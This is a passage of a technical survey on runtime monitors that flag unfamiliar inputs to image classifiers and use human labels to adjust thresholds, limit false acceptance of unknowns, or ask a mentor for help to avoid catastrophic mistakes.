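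*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) applied AAD to Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and treats an input as an outlier if only a few splits are needed to isolate it. The splits divide the input space into many small regions, each with its own score, so feedback can lower the score of one region without affecting the others. The detector performed significantly better with feedback than without it. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) presented another method for using an analyst's answers to adjust the ranking.

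AAD meets the definition of active monitoring, since each of the analyst's answers changes the monitor. However, it uses the analyst's time to find as many anomalies as possible near the top of the list, and does not estimate how many remain further down. Reweighting can raise an anomaly only if at least one detector scores it as unusual, so no choice of weights will bring an intruder's traffic to the analyst's attention if every detector scores it as ordinary.

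## Active monitoring of neural networks, 2021 to 2023

Bendale and Boult's open-world system was meant to learn new classes from the inputs it rejected, but their experiment used images that were already labelled. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger tested the full cycle in *Into the Unknown* (2021). Their monitor runs alongside an image classifier and requests a label for every image that looks unfamiliar. The system uses these labels either to adjust the monitor or to teach new classes to a copy of the classifier. The extended version, *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), adds a way to train the network so that the monitor works better.

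### Distance from a box

The monitor builds on the boxes that Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling had drawn around clusters of training images. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, left the box monitor out of a comparison of AUROCs because it has no single threshold to vary. The 2021 monitor replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance. Setting it up takes four steps:

1. Run labelled images through the trained network and record the neuron values in one late layer.
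2. Apply principal component analysis, which replaces these values with a smaller number of combinations that capture most of the variation between images.
3. Divide the images of each class into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around shared average positions.
4. For each cluster, store the centre c and the radius r_i of its bounding box in each dimension i.

When a new image arrives, the network predicts a class y, and the same transformation turns the neuron values into a point p. The monitor then computes

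d(p, y) = min over clusters of class y of max_i (|p_i − c_i| ÷ r_i)

and raises an alarm if the distance is above the threshold for class y, which starts at 1.

Suppose a class has one cluster with its centre at (0,0) and radii of 2 and 0.5. The point (1,1) is 1 unit from the centre in each dimension. Dividing by the radii gives 0.5 and 2, so its box distance is the larger value, 2, and the monitor raises an alarm. The point (1.4,0) is almost as far from the centre in ordinary distance, but its box distance is only 0.7, so the monitor accepts it. Kueffner and colleagues found ordinary distance unsuitable because neurons can have very different scales.

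The distance depends only on the dimension in which the point is farthest from the centre, measured in radii. A point 5% outside the box in each of 20 dimensions has a distance of 1.05, while a point three radii from the centre in one dimension and inside the box in the others has a distance of 3. Yahiaoui and colleagues later proposed a score that counts violations, which reverses this ranking by giving the first point 20 and the second 1.

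The monitor measures an image's distance only to the clusters of the predicted class. If the network misclassifies an image of a known class, the image may lie far from those clusters, so the monitor can catch this error too.

### Loosening the monitor or retraining the network

After each alarm, the system sends the labeller the image and its distance, which indicates how unusual the image is. It then adds the labelled image to its training data, and its next step depends on the label.

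If the label matches the network's prediction, the alarm was false. The system does not react to every false alarm. It tracks the share of alarms that were correct and adjusts the monitor only when this precision falls below 0.9. It then updates the cluster centres with the new images and raises the threshold t for the predicted class:

t_new = t + (d − t) × m/n

Here d is the distance of the image, m is the number of examples the system needs before it learns a new class, and n is the number of labelled examples it has of the predicted class. For example, with a threshold of 1, a distance of 1.6 and m/n equal to 0.5, the new threshold is 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. A similar image at a distance of 1.2 would no longer raise an alarm, but another at 1.6 still would.

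The ratio m/n limits the influence of one odd image on a class with many examples. By default, m is 5% of the average number of training images per class. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has about 6,000 images per class, so m is about 300. For a digit the network knew from the start, m/n is about 0.05, and the same false alarm would raise the threshold only to 1.03. For a digit it has just learned from 300 examples, m/n is 1, and the threshold would rise to 1.6.

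This works only if n includes the original training images. If n counted only images labelled during use, it could be 1 at the first false alarm, and the threshold would jump from 1 to 181.

If the label differs from the prediction, the alarm was correct. The system retrains its copy of the network in two situations:

- It has collected m examples of a new class.
- The accuracy of the current copy has fallen below 95% of the original network's accuracy.

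Retraining replaces the network's output layer with one that includes the new class, and uses both old and newly labelled images. The monitor gets clusters for the new class, with a threshold of 1. Kueffner and colleagues intend the retrained copy of the network to assist the monitor, not to replace the original.

The accuracy check uses only images that raised an alarm. These are likely to be harder than average, so the check probably underestimates the network's accuracy on the whole stream.

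### The experiment

Kueffner and colleagues report tests on five image collections. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, GTSRB has 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and EMNIST has 47 classes of handwritten characters. They trained each network on about half the classes and then presented images from all the classes in random order. They repeated each test five times with the images reshuffled.

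They compared four monitors under the same rules for retraining the network:

- The distance monitor worked as described above.
- The box monitor flagged images outside the original boxes.
- The softmax monitor flagged images with a top probability below 0.9.
- The random monitor flagged 5% of images, or 10% on EMNIST.

Each monitor could request labels for at most 5% of the collection, or 10% for EMNIST. The table gives average alarm precision and, in brackets, the highest number of known classes at the end.

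| Collection | Label budget | Distance | Box | Softmax | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 0.81 (10) | 0.60 (10) | 0.71 (10) | 0.48 (6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,000 | 0.74 (9) | 0.54 (9) | 0.70 (10) | 0.50 (8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 0.75 (10) | 0.61 (10) | 0.53 (10) | 0.41 (10) |
| GTSRB | 1,960 | 0.67 (37) | 0.70 (38) | 0.75 (34) | 0.29 (25) |
| EMNIST | 11,280 | 0.81 (42) | 0.71 (47) | 0.69 (47) | 0.39 (47) |

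Precision here is the share of alarms on images that the network got wrong, including misclassified images of known classes. It is therefore higher than the share of alarms caused by unknown classes, and the difference can be large when the network is inaccurate. If no unknown classes remain but the network still misclassifies 46% of images, about 46% of random alarms count as correct.

The distance monitor had the highest precision on four of the five collections. On traffic signs it came third, at 0.67 compared with 0.75 for softmax. Kueffner and colleagues suggest that traffic signs share many features, so once the system has learned most of them, a new sign can be very close to a known one.

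The distance threshold changed in response to false alarms while the softmax threshold stayed at 0.9, so the comparison doesn't show that distance is a better score than softmax. A monitor could also lower the softmax threshold after false alarms, but the researchers did not test one that did. On MNIST, they found that the changing threshold improved the distance monitor's precision, so at least part of its lead there may come from adjusting the threshold.

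Precision tended to fall over time for all four monitors. Kueffner and colleagues attribute this to the retrained networks, which had relatively few examples of the new classes. The falling share of images from unknown classes probably contributed too. It started at about half and shrank with each newly learned class, leaving fewer errors for the monitors to find.

### Learning new classes

No monitor was clearly the fastest at learning new classes. Some other monitor always learned at least as many classes as the distance monitor. On EMNIST, the distance monitor learned 42 of the 47 classes, while even the random monitor learned all of them.

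The random monitor's results depend largely on the size of the budget. On EMNIST, 11,280 random labels provide about 240 examples of each class, and the system needs about 120 to learn one. On CIFAR-10, the researchers reduced the requirement from 5% of the average class size to 1%, or about 50 images, and random labelling provides about 250. The random monitor learned every class in both cases. On MNIST, random labelling provides on average about 300 examples of each digit, roughly the number required, and the monitor learned only one new digit. When the budget is large, the number of classes learned is therefore a poor measure of how well a monitor chooses images.

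A monitor that flags more images collects examples faster but raises more false alarms. Flagging every image would be the fastest way to learn new classes, but its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, would be about 50% at the start. Kueffner and colleagues consider precision more important than speed, and the distance monitor had the highest precision in most of the tests.

It also made the fewest label requests on every collection except GTSRB. Its requests were frequent at first and became rarer as the system learned new classes. The other monitors could not adjust themselves, and the softmax monitor's requests tended to become more frequent. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that the retrained networks were less confident about new classes, which lowered their softmax scores.

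A falling rate of label requests saves the labeller time, but does not prove that the system has found the unknown classes, because raising the threshold reduces requests whether or not unknown classes remain in the stream.

### Accuracy after retraining

The table compares three networks on new images. The first column covers only the classes each network was trained on, and the other two columns cover all classes.

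| Collection | Trained on half the classes | Retrained during use | Trained on all classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| GTSRB | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| EMNIST | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

On MNIST and GTSRB, retraining during use was almost as good as full training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was only 0.54, compared with 0.79 for full training and about 0.42 for the original network left unchanged. The original network classified 83% of images from its five classes correctly, but could not correctly classify any from the other five.

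The low result for CIFAR-10 is unsurprising, since the system could add a class after about 50 labelled images, while full training uses 5,000 per class. Learning to classify a new class reliably can take many more labels than recognising that it is new.

On a laptop processor, the average time to retrain the network ranged from 19 seconds to 6 minutes. Rebuilding the monitor took about a minute on MNIST and 41 minutes on CIFAR-10, where the monitor used a slower form of principal component analysis. Kueffner and colleagues point out that this averages only milliseconds per image, so the system can run in real time. But the work comes all at once, and a single update on CIFAR-10 took about 46 minutes. Images that arrived in the meantime would have to wait or go through the old network and monitor.

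### Unknowns that raise no alarm

Because the system requests labels only for images that raise an alarm, it can't count the unknowns it accepts. It probably accepted many in these experiments, since about half the images were from unknown classes at first and all the monitors raised alarms at a much lower rate.

Suppose a monitor flags 200 of the first 1,000 images with a precision of 0.81. The labels show that 162 alarms were correct. Since 500 of the images belong to unknown classes, at least 338 of those passed as known. Kueffner and colleagues report precision, request rates, classes learned and accuracy for the active monitors, but no false-acceptance rates.

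The missing labels also bias the monitor toward higher thresholds, because a false alarm can raise the threshold but a missed unknown can't lower it. For example, images of an unknown class at a distance of about 1.2 from a known class raise alarms when the threshold is 1, but not after the false alarm in the earlier example raises it to 1.3. The system may then never collect enough examples to learn the class.

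In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) study one-sided feedback theoretically. Their learner labels each input 0 or 1 and sees the true label only when it predicts 1. An active monitor gets the same feedback if 1 stands for an alarm.

Raman and colleagues consider families of rules in which one rule is always right. Depending on the family, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes over T inputs stays bounded, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T. For a million inputs, √T is 1,000. A learner that saw every label would make only a bounded number of mistakes on the √T families, so one-sided feedback can cause mistakes that no learning method avoids. These results are for the worst possible sequence of inputs, so they don't predict how many unknowns a particular image monitor will miss.

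Labelling an audit sample of the accepted images would reveal some of the missed unknowns, and later methods use such labels to limit false acceptances.

### Rare unknowns and real labellers

Few deployed classifiers receive a stream in which half the images belong to unknown classes. The MNIST results can be used to estimate roughly what precision would be if errors were rarer. The random monitor's precision of 0.48 suggests that the network was wrong on about 48% of images, so a monitor with a precision of 0.81 must flag wrongly classified images about 4.6 times as often as correctly classified ones. If that ratio stayed the same, precision would be about 20% if the network were wrong on 5% of images, and about 4% if it were wrong on 1%.

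Rare classes also take longer to learn. If a new class makes up 5 in every 1,000 images, the system needs about 60,000 images to collect 300 examples, even if every example of the class raises an alarm. Kueffner and colleagues leave streams with rare novelties for future work.

They also assume a labeller who is always right and answers immediately. In the experiments, each image's existing label served as the answer. They suggest that a person could instead label images in batches, which would only delay adaptation. They acknowledge that a labeller who is always right may not exist in fields such as medical imaging.

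Wrong labels could be more harmful than late ones. If a doctor mistakes a new disease for the known one that the network predicted, the system records a false alarm. It may then raise the threshold for the known disease, which makes further cases of the new disease less likely to reach the doctor. Testing with real labellers is still uncommon. *CHILD* (2026) describes a detector for clinical use with a strict limit on physicians' reviews, but it also used existing dataset labels in place of physicians' answers.

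The choice of unknown classes also limits the results. In each test they came from the same collection as the known classes, so a monitor could not succeed just by recognising a different source. Adding images from other sources could have changed the results considerably. When Azeem and colleagues compared monitors on a network trained on MNIST, GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, had the highest AUROC on digits with added noise (0.89) but an AUROC of 0.00 on digits with inverted colours. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) criticises its own evaluation for using pictures of clothing as the only unknowns for a digit classifier.

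### Training the network to suit the monitor

In the extended version of 2023, Kueffner and colleagues train the network to pack the training images of each class more tightly in feature space. When the images are widely spread, the boxes around them are large, and unknown images are more likely to fall inside. Lowering the threshold would also catch more of these unknown images, but it would flag more unusual images of known classes.

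The method works by reducing the distances of known images. The distance loss of a training image is its distance d to the nearest cluster of its true class. Minimising this alone would make the network forget how to classify, so the researchers combine it with the usual classification loss:

loss = αβ × distance loss + (1 − α) × classification loss

The factor β is the total classification loss divided by the total distance loss, which puts the two on the same scale. The weight α depends on the network's current accuracy a and a minimum accuracy a_min chosen by the user:

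α = 1 − 10^(−γ), where γ = (max(a, a_min) − a_min) ÷ (1 − a_min)

With a minimum accuracy of 90%, α is 0.9 when the network classifies every image correctly and 0.68 when its accuracy is 95%. When accuracy is 90% or below, α is 0, so training focuses only on classification until accuracy rises above 90%.

Every change to the network also moves the features, so the clusters become outdated. The researchers therefore rebuild the monitor after each pass through the training data until halfway through training. Stopping then saves time and gives the network a fixed target.

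The largest benefit was on traffic signs, where the distance monitor had been weakest. The highest number of signs learned rose from 37 to 42 out of 43, while precision stayed at 0.67. The softmax monitor had higher precision but learned only 34 signs. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, precision rose by 0.01 and the number of classes learned did not change.

Kueffner and colleagues also tested the training method without any labelling during use. They varied how many classes the network knew and how many unknown ones it encountered. The monitor became more accurate in almost all tests, mainly because it caught more errors, and the network's own accuracy stayed about the same. The gains were largest with several unknown classes. False alarms became rarer on MNIST and sometimes more common on the other two datasets, but in all except one test the detection rate rose by more than the false-alarm rate.

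Tighter clusters help only if the unknown images don't move into them too. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats. The distance loss doesn't train such a network to separate dogs from cats, because it uses only images of known classes.

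## Using labels to guarantee a limit on accepted unknowns, 2024 to 2026

The monitor that Kueffner and colleagues tested requests labels only for inputs that raise an alarm. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a monitor that also requests labels for a sample of the inputs it accepts. This monitor uses the labels to keep the false-acceptance rate below a limit that the user chooses, such as 5%. It works with any score and adjusts only the threshold.

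Vishwakarma and colleagues report that the usual thresholds, which accept 95% of known inputs, can also accept between 60% and 96% of the unknowns on the OpenOOD benchmark. But when the unknowns resemble known classes, a strict limit rejects many known inputs. In the earlier example with near unknowns, reducing false acceptance from 36% to 5% requires raising the threshold from 2.355 to 3.645. That threshold accepts only 64% of the known inputs, and a person has to classify the other 36%.

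### Auditing accepted inputs

A developer could calculate the threshold of 3.645 only by knowing how the unknowns score. The monitor has to learn this from labels, in five steps:

1. Start with a threshold above every possible score, so that the labeller sees every input.
2. Score each new input. If the score is at or below the threshold, reject the input and ask for its label. Otherwise accept it, but still ask for its label with probability p.
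3. Use the unknowns labelled so far to estimate the false-acceptance rate at each of many candidate thresholds.
4. Add a margin for sampling error to each estimate.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, and use it for the next input.

The lowest safe threshold accepts the most known inputs, so it also needs the fewest labels.

The labeller sees every rejected unknown but only some of the accepted ones, so the estimate has to correct for this. Suppose 400 unknowns have arrived and the monitor has accepted 20 of them, a rate of 5%. With an audit probability of p = 0.2, audits find about 4 of the 20. Dividing these 4 by the 384 labelled unknowns would give a rate of about 1%. The monitor therefore gives each audited miss a weight of 1/p = 5, so the 4 misses count as 20.

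Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is right on average. In the proof, they divide by the number of all unknowns that have arrived, including unlabelled ones such as the 16 in the example. A monitor can't count the unlabelled unknowns, but it can divide by the total weight instead, which here is 380 + 4 × 5 = 400.

Rejected unknowns help to assess lower thresholds. If the monitor rejects an input with a score of 3 at a threshold of 4, and the labeller identifies it as unknown, then a threshold of 2 would have accepted an unknown. The monitor can therefore estimate the error rate of a lower threshold before using it.

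Audits correct some errors because the system outputs the labeller's answer whenever it has one. With a false-acceptance rate of 5% and an audit probability of p = 0.2, 4% of unknowns end up labelled as a known class.

### A margin that holds at all times

The monitor recalculates its threshold after every input, and one estimate that is far too low can make it choose an unsafe threshold. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is meant for a single check at a time fixed in advance. If a monitor relied on 20 such bounds, all independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one failed. The risk grows more slowly than this because successive checks share most of their data.

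A confidence sequence avoids the problem. It is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, however long the series, so the user can look at the results at any time and stop whenever they like. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) credits Darling and Robbins with introducing the idea in 1967.

Vishwakarma and colleagues use the margin

√( (3c/N) × [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)] )

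where N is the number of unknown examples, L is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the accepted probability that the bound ever fails. The double logarithm comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its true value over time. It grows very slowly: ln ln N is 1.9 for a thousand examples and 2.6 for a million.

The factor c accounts for the extra uncertainty from audits:

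c = 1 − β + β/p²

Here β is the share of the labelled unknowns that audits found. If the true false-acceptance rate is 5%, c is about 1.25 with p = 0.2 and about 2.05 with p = 0.05. The monitor therefore needs more unknown examples for the same margin when it audits less often.

Standard confidence sequences assume independent data, but here earlier labels determine the threshold, which affects whether the next input gets a label. Vishwakarma and colleagues show that the accumulated estimation error is still a martingale (its expected next value equals its current value), so they can use a version of the law that doesn't require independence.

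### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-acceptance rate stays within the limit at all times after the monitor has collected a minimum number of unknown examples. The experiments use δ = 0.2, for which the minimum is about 640 examples before audits begin.

The theorem assumes that inputs arrive independently, that the known and unknown distributions and the share of unknowns stay fixed, that extreme scores are rare, and that the labels are correct. Unlike the 2018 method of Liu and colleagues, the monitor can be used without knowing what share of inputs is unknown.

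The theorem also gives an upper bound on how long the monitor takes to find its first usable threshold. The main term of this bound is proportional to 1/(γα²), where γ is the share of unknowns and α is the limit on false acceptance. Halving γ doubles the bound, and halving α roughly quadruples it.

Related work gives similar guarantees in more general settings. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines the goal as keeping every risk in a sequence within a tolerance, with a chosen probability. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) allows the probability of requesting a label to vary between inputs, as long as it stays above a minimum. A monitor could therefore request labels more often for suspicious inputs and keep this kind of guarantee.

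The limit applies to the average over all unknowns, so a monitor can meet it while accepting every input from a rare unknown class. Suppose 3% of unknown scans show a new disease, and the monitor accepts all of them. If it also accepts 2% of the other unknown scans, its false-acceptance rate is 4.9%, which is within a 5% limit.

### The cost in labels

Vishwakarma and colleagues measured the waiting time on simulated scores, with a 5% limit and p = 0.2. Scores for known inputs followed a normal distribution with mean 5.5, and scores for unknown inputs followed one with mean −6, both with a standard deviation of 4. The table gives averages over ten runs. The last two columns show how many inputs it took for the false-acceptance rate to come within 2.5 and 1 percentage points of the limit.

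| Share of unknowns | First usable threshold | Unknowns seen by then | Within 2.5 points | Within 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,770 inputs | 354 | 6,500 | 40,240 |
| 10% | 3,549 inputs | 355 | 17,312 | 50,748 |
| 5% | 7,054 inputs | 353 | 32,473 | 53,971 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 inputs | 354 | 37,534 | 93,011 |

The first threshold always came after about 354 unknowns, because the margin depends on the number of unknown examples, not the total number of inputs. Until then, a person has to label every input. When 2.5% of inputs are unknown, this means labelling about 13,800 known inputs to find 354 unknown ones.

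These waits are much shorter than the theorem would allow, because the experiments used a smaller margin with the same general form:

0.5 × √( (c/N) × [ln ln(0.75cN) + ln(1/δ)] )

With δ = 0.2 and no audits yet, this margin falls to 5% at about 330 unknowns, close to the observed 354. The proved margin, with 1,000 candidate thresholds, falls to 5% at about 16,600 unknowns. If 2.5% of inputs are unknowns, a person would have to label more than 660,000 inputs before the monitor could accept any on its own.

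The researchers chose the smaller constants by simulating coin tosses and keeping the average failure rate below 5%. They measured failure at each number of tosses separately, which is a weaker test than requiring the bound to hold for every number of tosses at once. The simulation therefore supports the smaller margin but does not prove that the guarantee holds with it.

In the tests with fixed distributions, the monitor kept false acceptance below 5%, but not when the researchers removed the margin and relied on the estimate alone. In this simulation, a fixed threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs would accept about 11% of the unknowns. The best threshold within the 5% limit accepts 89% of known inputs, only 6 percentage points fewer.

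Labelling continues after the monitor has found a threshold. With p = 0.2, a person still checks every input the monitor rejects and a fifth of those it accepts. Suppose 2.5% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, and the monitor accepts 5% of the unknown inputs and 90% of the known ones. Checking a fifth of the accepted inputs then takes about 1,760 labels and finds only two or three unknowns.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also criticizes simple random sampling when errors are rare. Its method divides inputs into groups and samples the more suspicious groups more heavily, which estimates the error rate more accurately with the same number of labels. *CHILD* fixes the label budget at 5% of inputs but does not guarantee a limit on false acceptance. Its average FPR95 on four medical benchmarks was still 60%.

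### When the unknown classes change

The false-acceptance rate at a given threshold changes if the unknowns change, but not if only the known inputs or the share of unknowns changes. Vishwakarma and colleagues simulated a change in the unknowns by moving their mean score from −6 to −5 after 50,000 of 100,000 inputs. A threshold that accepted 5% of the old unknowns would accept about 8% of the new ones.

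If the monitor keeps all its data, the old examples hide the change. When 20% of inputs are unknowns, about 10,000 unknowns have arrived by the halfway point. After another 2,500 unknowns, the combined estimate at the old threshold is only 5.6%, so the monitor raises its threshold too little.

The researchers therefore based the estimate on only the most recent unknown examples, and signalled a change when the estimate minus the margin exceeded the limit. A smaller window adapts faster but gives a wider margin. Calculated as in the experiments, the margin is at least 4.1 percentage points for a window of 500 unknowns, so the estimate could be at most 0.9% under a 5% limit. A window of 5,000 reduces the margin to 1.4 points, and one of 10,000 reduces it to 1.0. But when 20% of inputs are unknown, it takes 25,000 inputs to completely replace the examples in a 5,000-example window.

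They ran a similar test on a CIFAR-10 network. The unknowns were digits, house numbers and textures in the first half, and photographs from three other collections, including CIFAR-100, in the second. After the change, the monitor exceeded the limit for a while before recovering, again sooner with a smaller window.

A more cautious version discards its data after detecting a change and sends everything to the labeller until it has found a new safe threshold. This stops further false acceptances but repeats the starting phase, which needs many labels. In the simulation, a window of 10,000 was a good compromise. A window of 5,000 detected the change sooner but couldn't get as close to the best threshold. None of these versions prevents errors between the change and its detection, and the theorem does not cover this period.

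### ASAT: relearning the score

Changing the threshold can't separate known from unknown inputs that have the same score. *ASAT* (adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold; Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) therefore also uses the labelled unknowns to learn a new score.

The new score comes from a small two-layer network that takes the original classifier's features as input. Training minimises

−(true-acceptance rate) + 1.5 × (false-acceptance rate)

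Both rates count yes-or-no decisions, which provide no useful gradient for training. Yamada and colleagues replace each decision with a smooth function of the distance between the score and the threshold. An input that scores 0.02 above the threshold counts as 73% accepted, and one that scores 0.1 above it counts as 99% accepted.

In the tests with fixed distributions, ASAT retrained the score after every 100 new unknowns at first, and later after every 500 or 1,000. It used a new score only if that score accepted clearly more known inputs than the old one. Because the threshold found in training might violate the limit, ASAT discarded it and chose another with the audit method.

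The table compares this with the two simpler approaches, using CIFAR-10 as the known classes and a 5% limit. The figures for the fixed approach come from the OpenOOD benchmark.

| Approach | Score | Threshold | False acceptance | True acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | fixed | fixed | 32% to 91% | 95% |
| Threshold only | fixed | updated | below 5% | limited by the original score |
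| ASAT | relearned | updated | below 5% | over 40% higher than threshold only, starting from the energy score |

The gain of over 40% came in tests with near unknowns, either CIFAR-100 alone or a mixture of three photograph collections. ASAT took longer to reach its first usable threshold. Each new score is another chance for the bound to fail, so the researchers used a wider margin, which requires more unknown examples. On simulated data with 20% unknowns, ASAT needed 2,534 inputs, compared with 1,770 for the threshold-only method.

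Labels alone do not guarantee a limit on accepted unknowns. Yamada and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, using a network of the same size, to separate the same known and unknown classes. It learned to tell them apart, but its false-acceptance rate exceeded 5% because nothing in its training enforced the limit.

They also varied the limit on the simulated data. The table gives the results after 100,000 inputs, a fifth of them unknown.

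| Limit | First usable threshold | False acceptance | True acceptance | Best possible true acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 66,004 inputs | 0.2% | 49.6% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 2,534 inputs | 4.2% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 672 inputs | 9.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 209 inputs | 19.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% made the wait 26 times longer, close to the factor of 25 expected from the 1/α² term. A person had to label two thirds of the stream before the monitor accepted anything. Even at the end, the wide margin kept false acceptance far below the limit and caused many unnecessary rejections.

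The audit rate had less effect. With a 5% limit on accepted unknowns, auditing 5% of accepted inputs took 36,235 labels in total and gave a true acceptance rate of 86.8%, while auditing 40% took 59,535 labels and gave 87.5%. At the 5% audit rate, most labels went to rejected inputs, so auditing even less would save few labels.

### Specialising in past unknowns

A relearned score can work worse than the original on a new kind of unknown. When the unknowns changed from photographs of places to CIFAR-100, ASAT's false-acceptance rate rose further above the limit than the threshold-only method's, because ASAT's score had specialised in the old unknowns. Lee and Kang found the same weakness in passive detectors fitted to one collection.

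ASAT can correct the problem because it keeps receiving labels. Its false-acceptance rate soon fell back below 5%, and it accepted more known inputs than the threshold-only method both before and after the change. Among windows of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 unknowns, the smaller ones shortened the violation but limited the final true-acceptance rate. Violations occurred when the unknowns changed from far to near, but not from near to far.

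### The proof and the tested version

The proof for ASAT covers a safer variant than the one in the experiments. The tested version uses the same labelled unknowns to train the score and to estimate its false-acceptance rate. A score trained to reject particular examples will probably reject them more reliably than new ones, so this estimate can be too low.

In the safer variant, only unknowns that arrive after training count towards the estimate. The old score stays in use until the new one has a threshold that meets the limit. As long as the distributions don't change, the false-acceptance rate then stays within the limit through every change of score with probability at least 1 − δ.

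The safer variant would adapt more slowly. In the simulation, the monitor needed about 500 unknowns to find its first threshold, but ASAT initially retrained after every 100. Unless the system retrained less often, a new score would still be waiting for its threshold while several later ones were already in training. The proved margin would lengthen this wait.

Yamada and colleagues acknowledge the difference and describe their results as empirical evidence for the practical version. That evidence is fairly consistent, since false acceptance stayed below the limit in all their tests with fixed distributions. They do not explain why reusing the training examples works so well.

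### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

A 5% limit can still allow many errors in total. If 20,000 of 100,000 inputs are unknown, the limit lets the monitor accept 1,000 of them. If each of those had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance that none did would be 37%.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) try to limit the total risk of catastrophe over T rounds. In each round, a learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it in all T rounds. The learner never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

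"Regret" is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The goal is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

This requires some way to apply an answer to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": copying the mentor's action from one input to another lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 mm on X-rays, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If L were 0.1 per millimetre, copying the decision from one X-ray to the other would add at most one percentage point of risk.

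### Why some tasks need constant supervision

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, chosen at random, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Both actions are safe at the edges of a section, and the wrong one becomes slightly risky towards the middle, so the risk stays within the assumed limit on how quickly it can change.

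Suppose there are a hundred million rounds, a million sections and 10,000 questions, with L = 1. The learner asks no questions in at least 99% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action has an average risk of one in four million, but the learner takes around 50 million of them, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 240,000.

The learner can succeed if it knows in advance a simpler family of policies that includes the mentor's. A finite VC dimension for this family is sufficient when the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If the inputs can come in any sequence, it is sufficient for the family to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure of complexity.

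The algorithm for these cases has two parts. The first limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weight for each candidate policy and lowering it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. To make these comparisons, it queries the mentor at random, even about familiar inputs, much like an audit sample. The second part limits the harm from each mistake by querying the mentor whenever the input is too far from every input for which the mentor has already chosen the proposed action. The KWIK framework, by contrast, requires every prediction to be accurate.

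### How the bounds depend on the number of features

For inputs with n features, regret is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T. The number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times a logarithmic factor. Both bounds meet the goal as T approaches infinity, but progress is extremely slow when n is large.

The later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues replaces the first part of the algorithm with any suitable learning method, which gives different exponents. The table shows only the powers of T, calculated for a million rounds. The full bounds also contain constants and logarithms, so the figures illustrate growth rates and do not predict results.

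| Features | Questions, 2024 | Regret, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Regret, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 0.93 | 934,000 | 0.93 |

With 100 features, the bounds allow the learner to request a label in nearly every round. The results therefore show that safe learning is possible in principle, but not that it would be practical for an image network, which can have 2,048 features. The 2025 paper also extends the result to tasks where the learner must earn rewards and mistakes can permanently change its situation.

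### Safe actions and unknown classes

The learner in this work doesn't have to decide whether an input belongs to a known class. If a new disease needs the same treatment as a known one, treating it as the known disease causes no loss, but a monitor that limits false acceptance would count this as an error. The learner may also ask about a patient with a known disease whose scan is unlike any it has asked about before, while the monitor could accept that scan.

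The theory also relies more heavily on distance than the audit method does. Vishwakarma and colleagues' method can meet its limit even with a poor score, because audits reveal the misses and the monitor raises its threshold. Plaut and colleagues need distances that reflect which inputs call for similar actions, and suggest that an out-of-distribution score could supply them. But in the network that placed dogs among cats, a dog would be close to many familiar inputs. If dogs and cats needed different actions, the distance check would not trigger a query.

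## Choosing what to label and the limits of human labellers, 2022 to 2026

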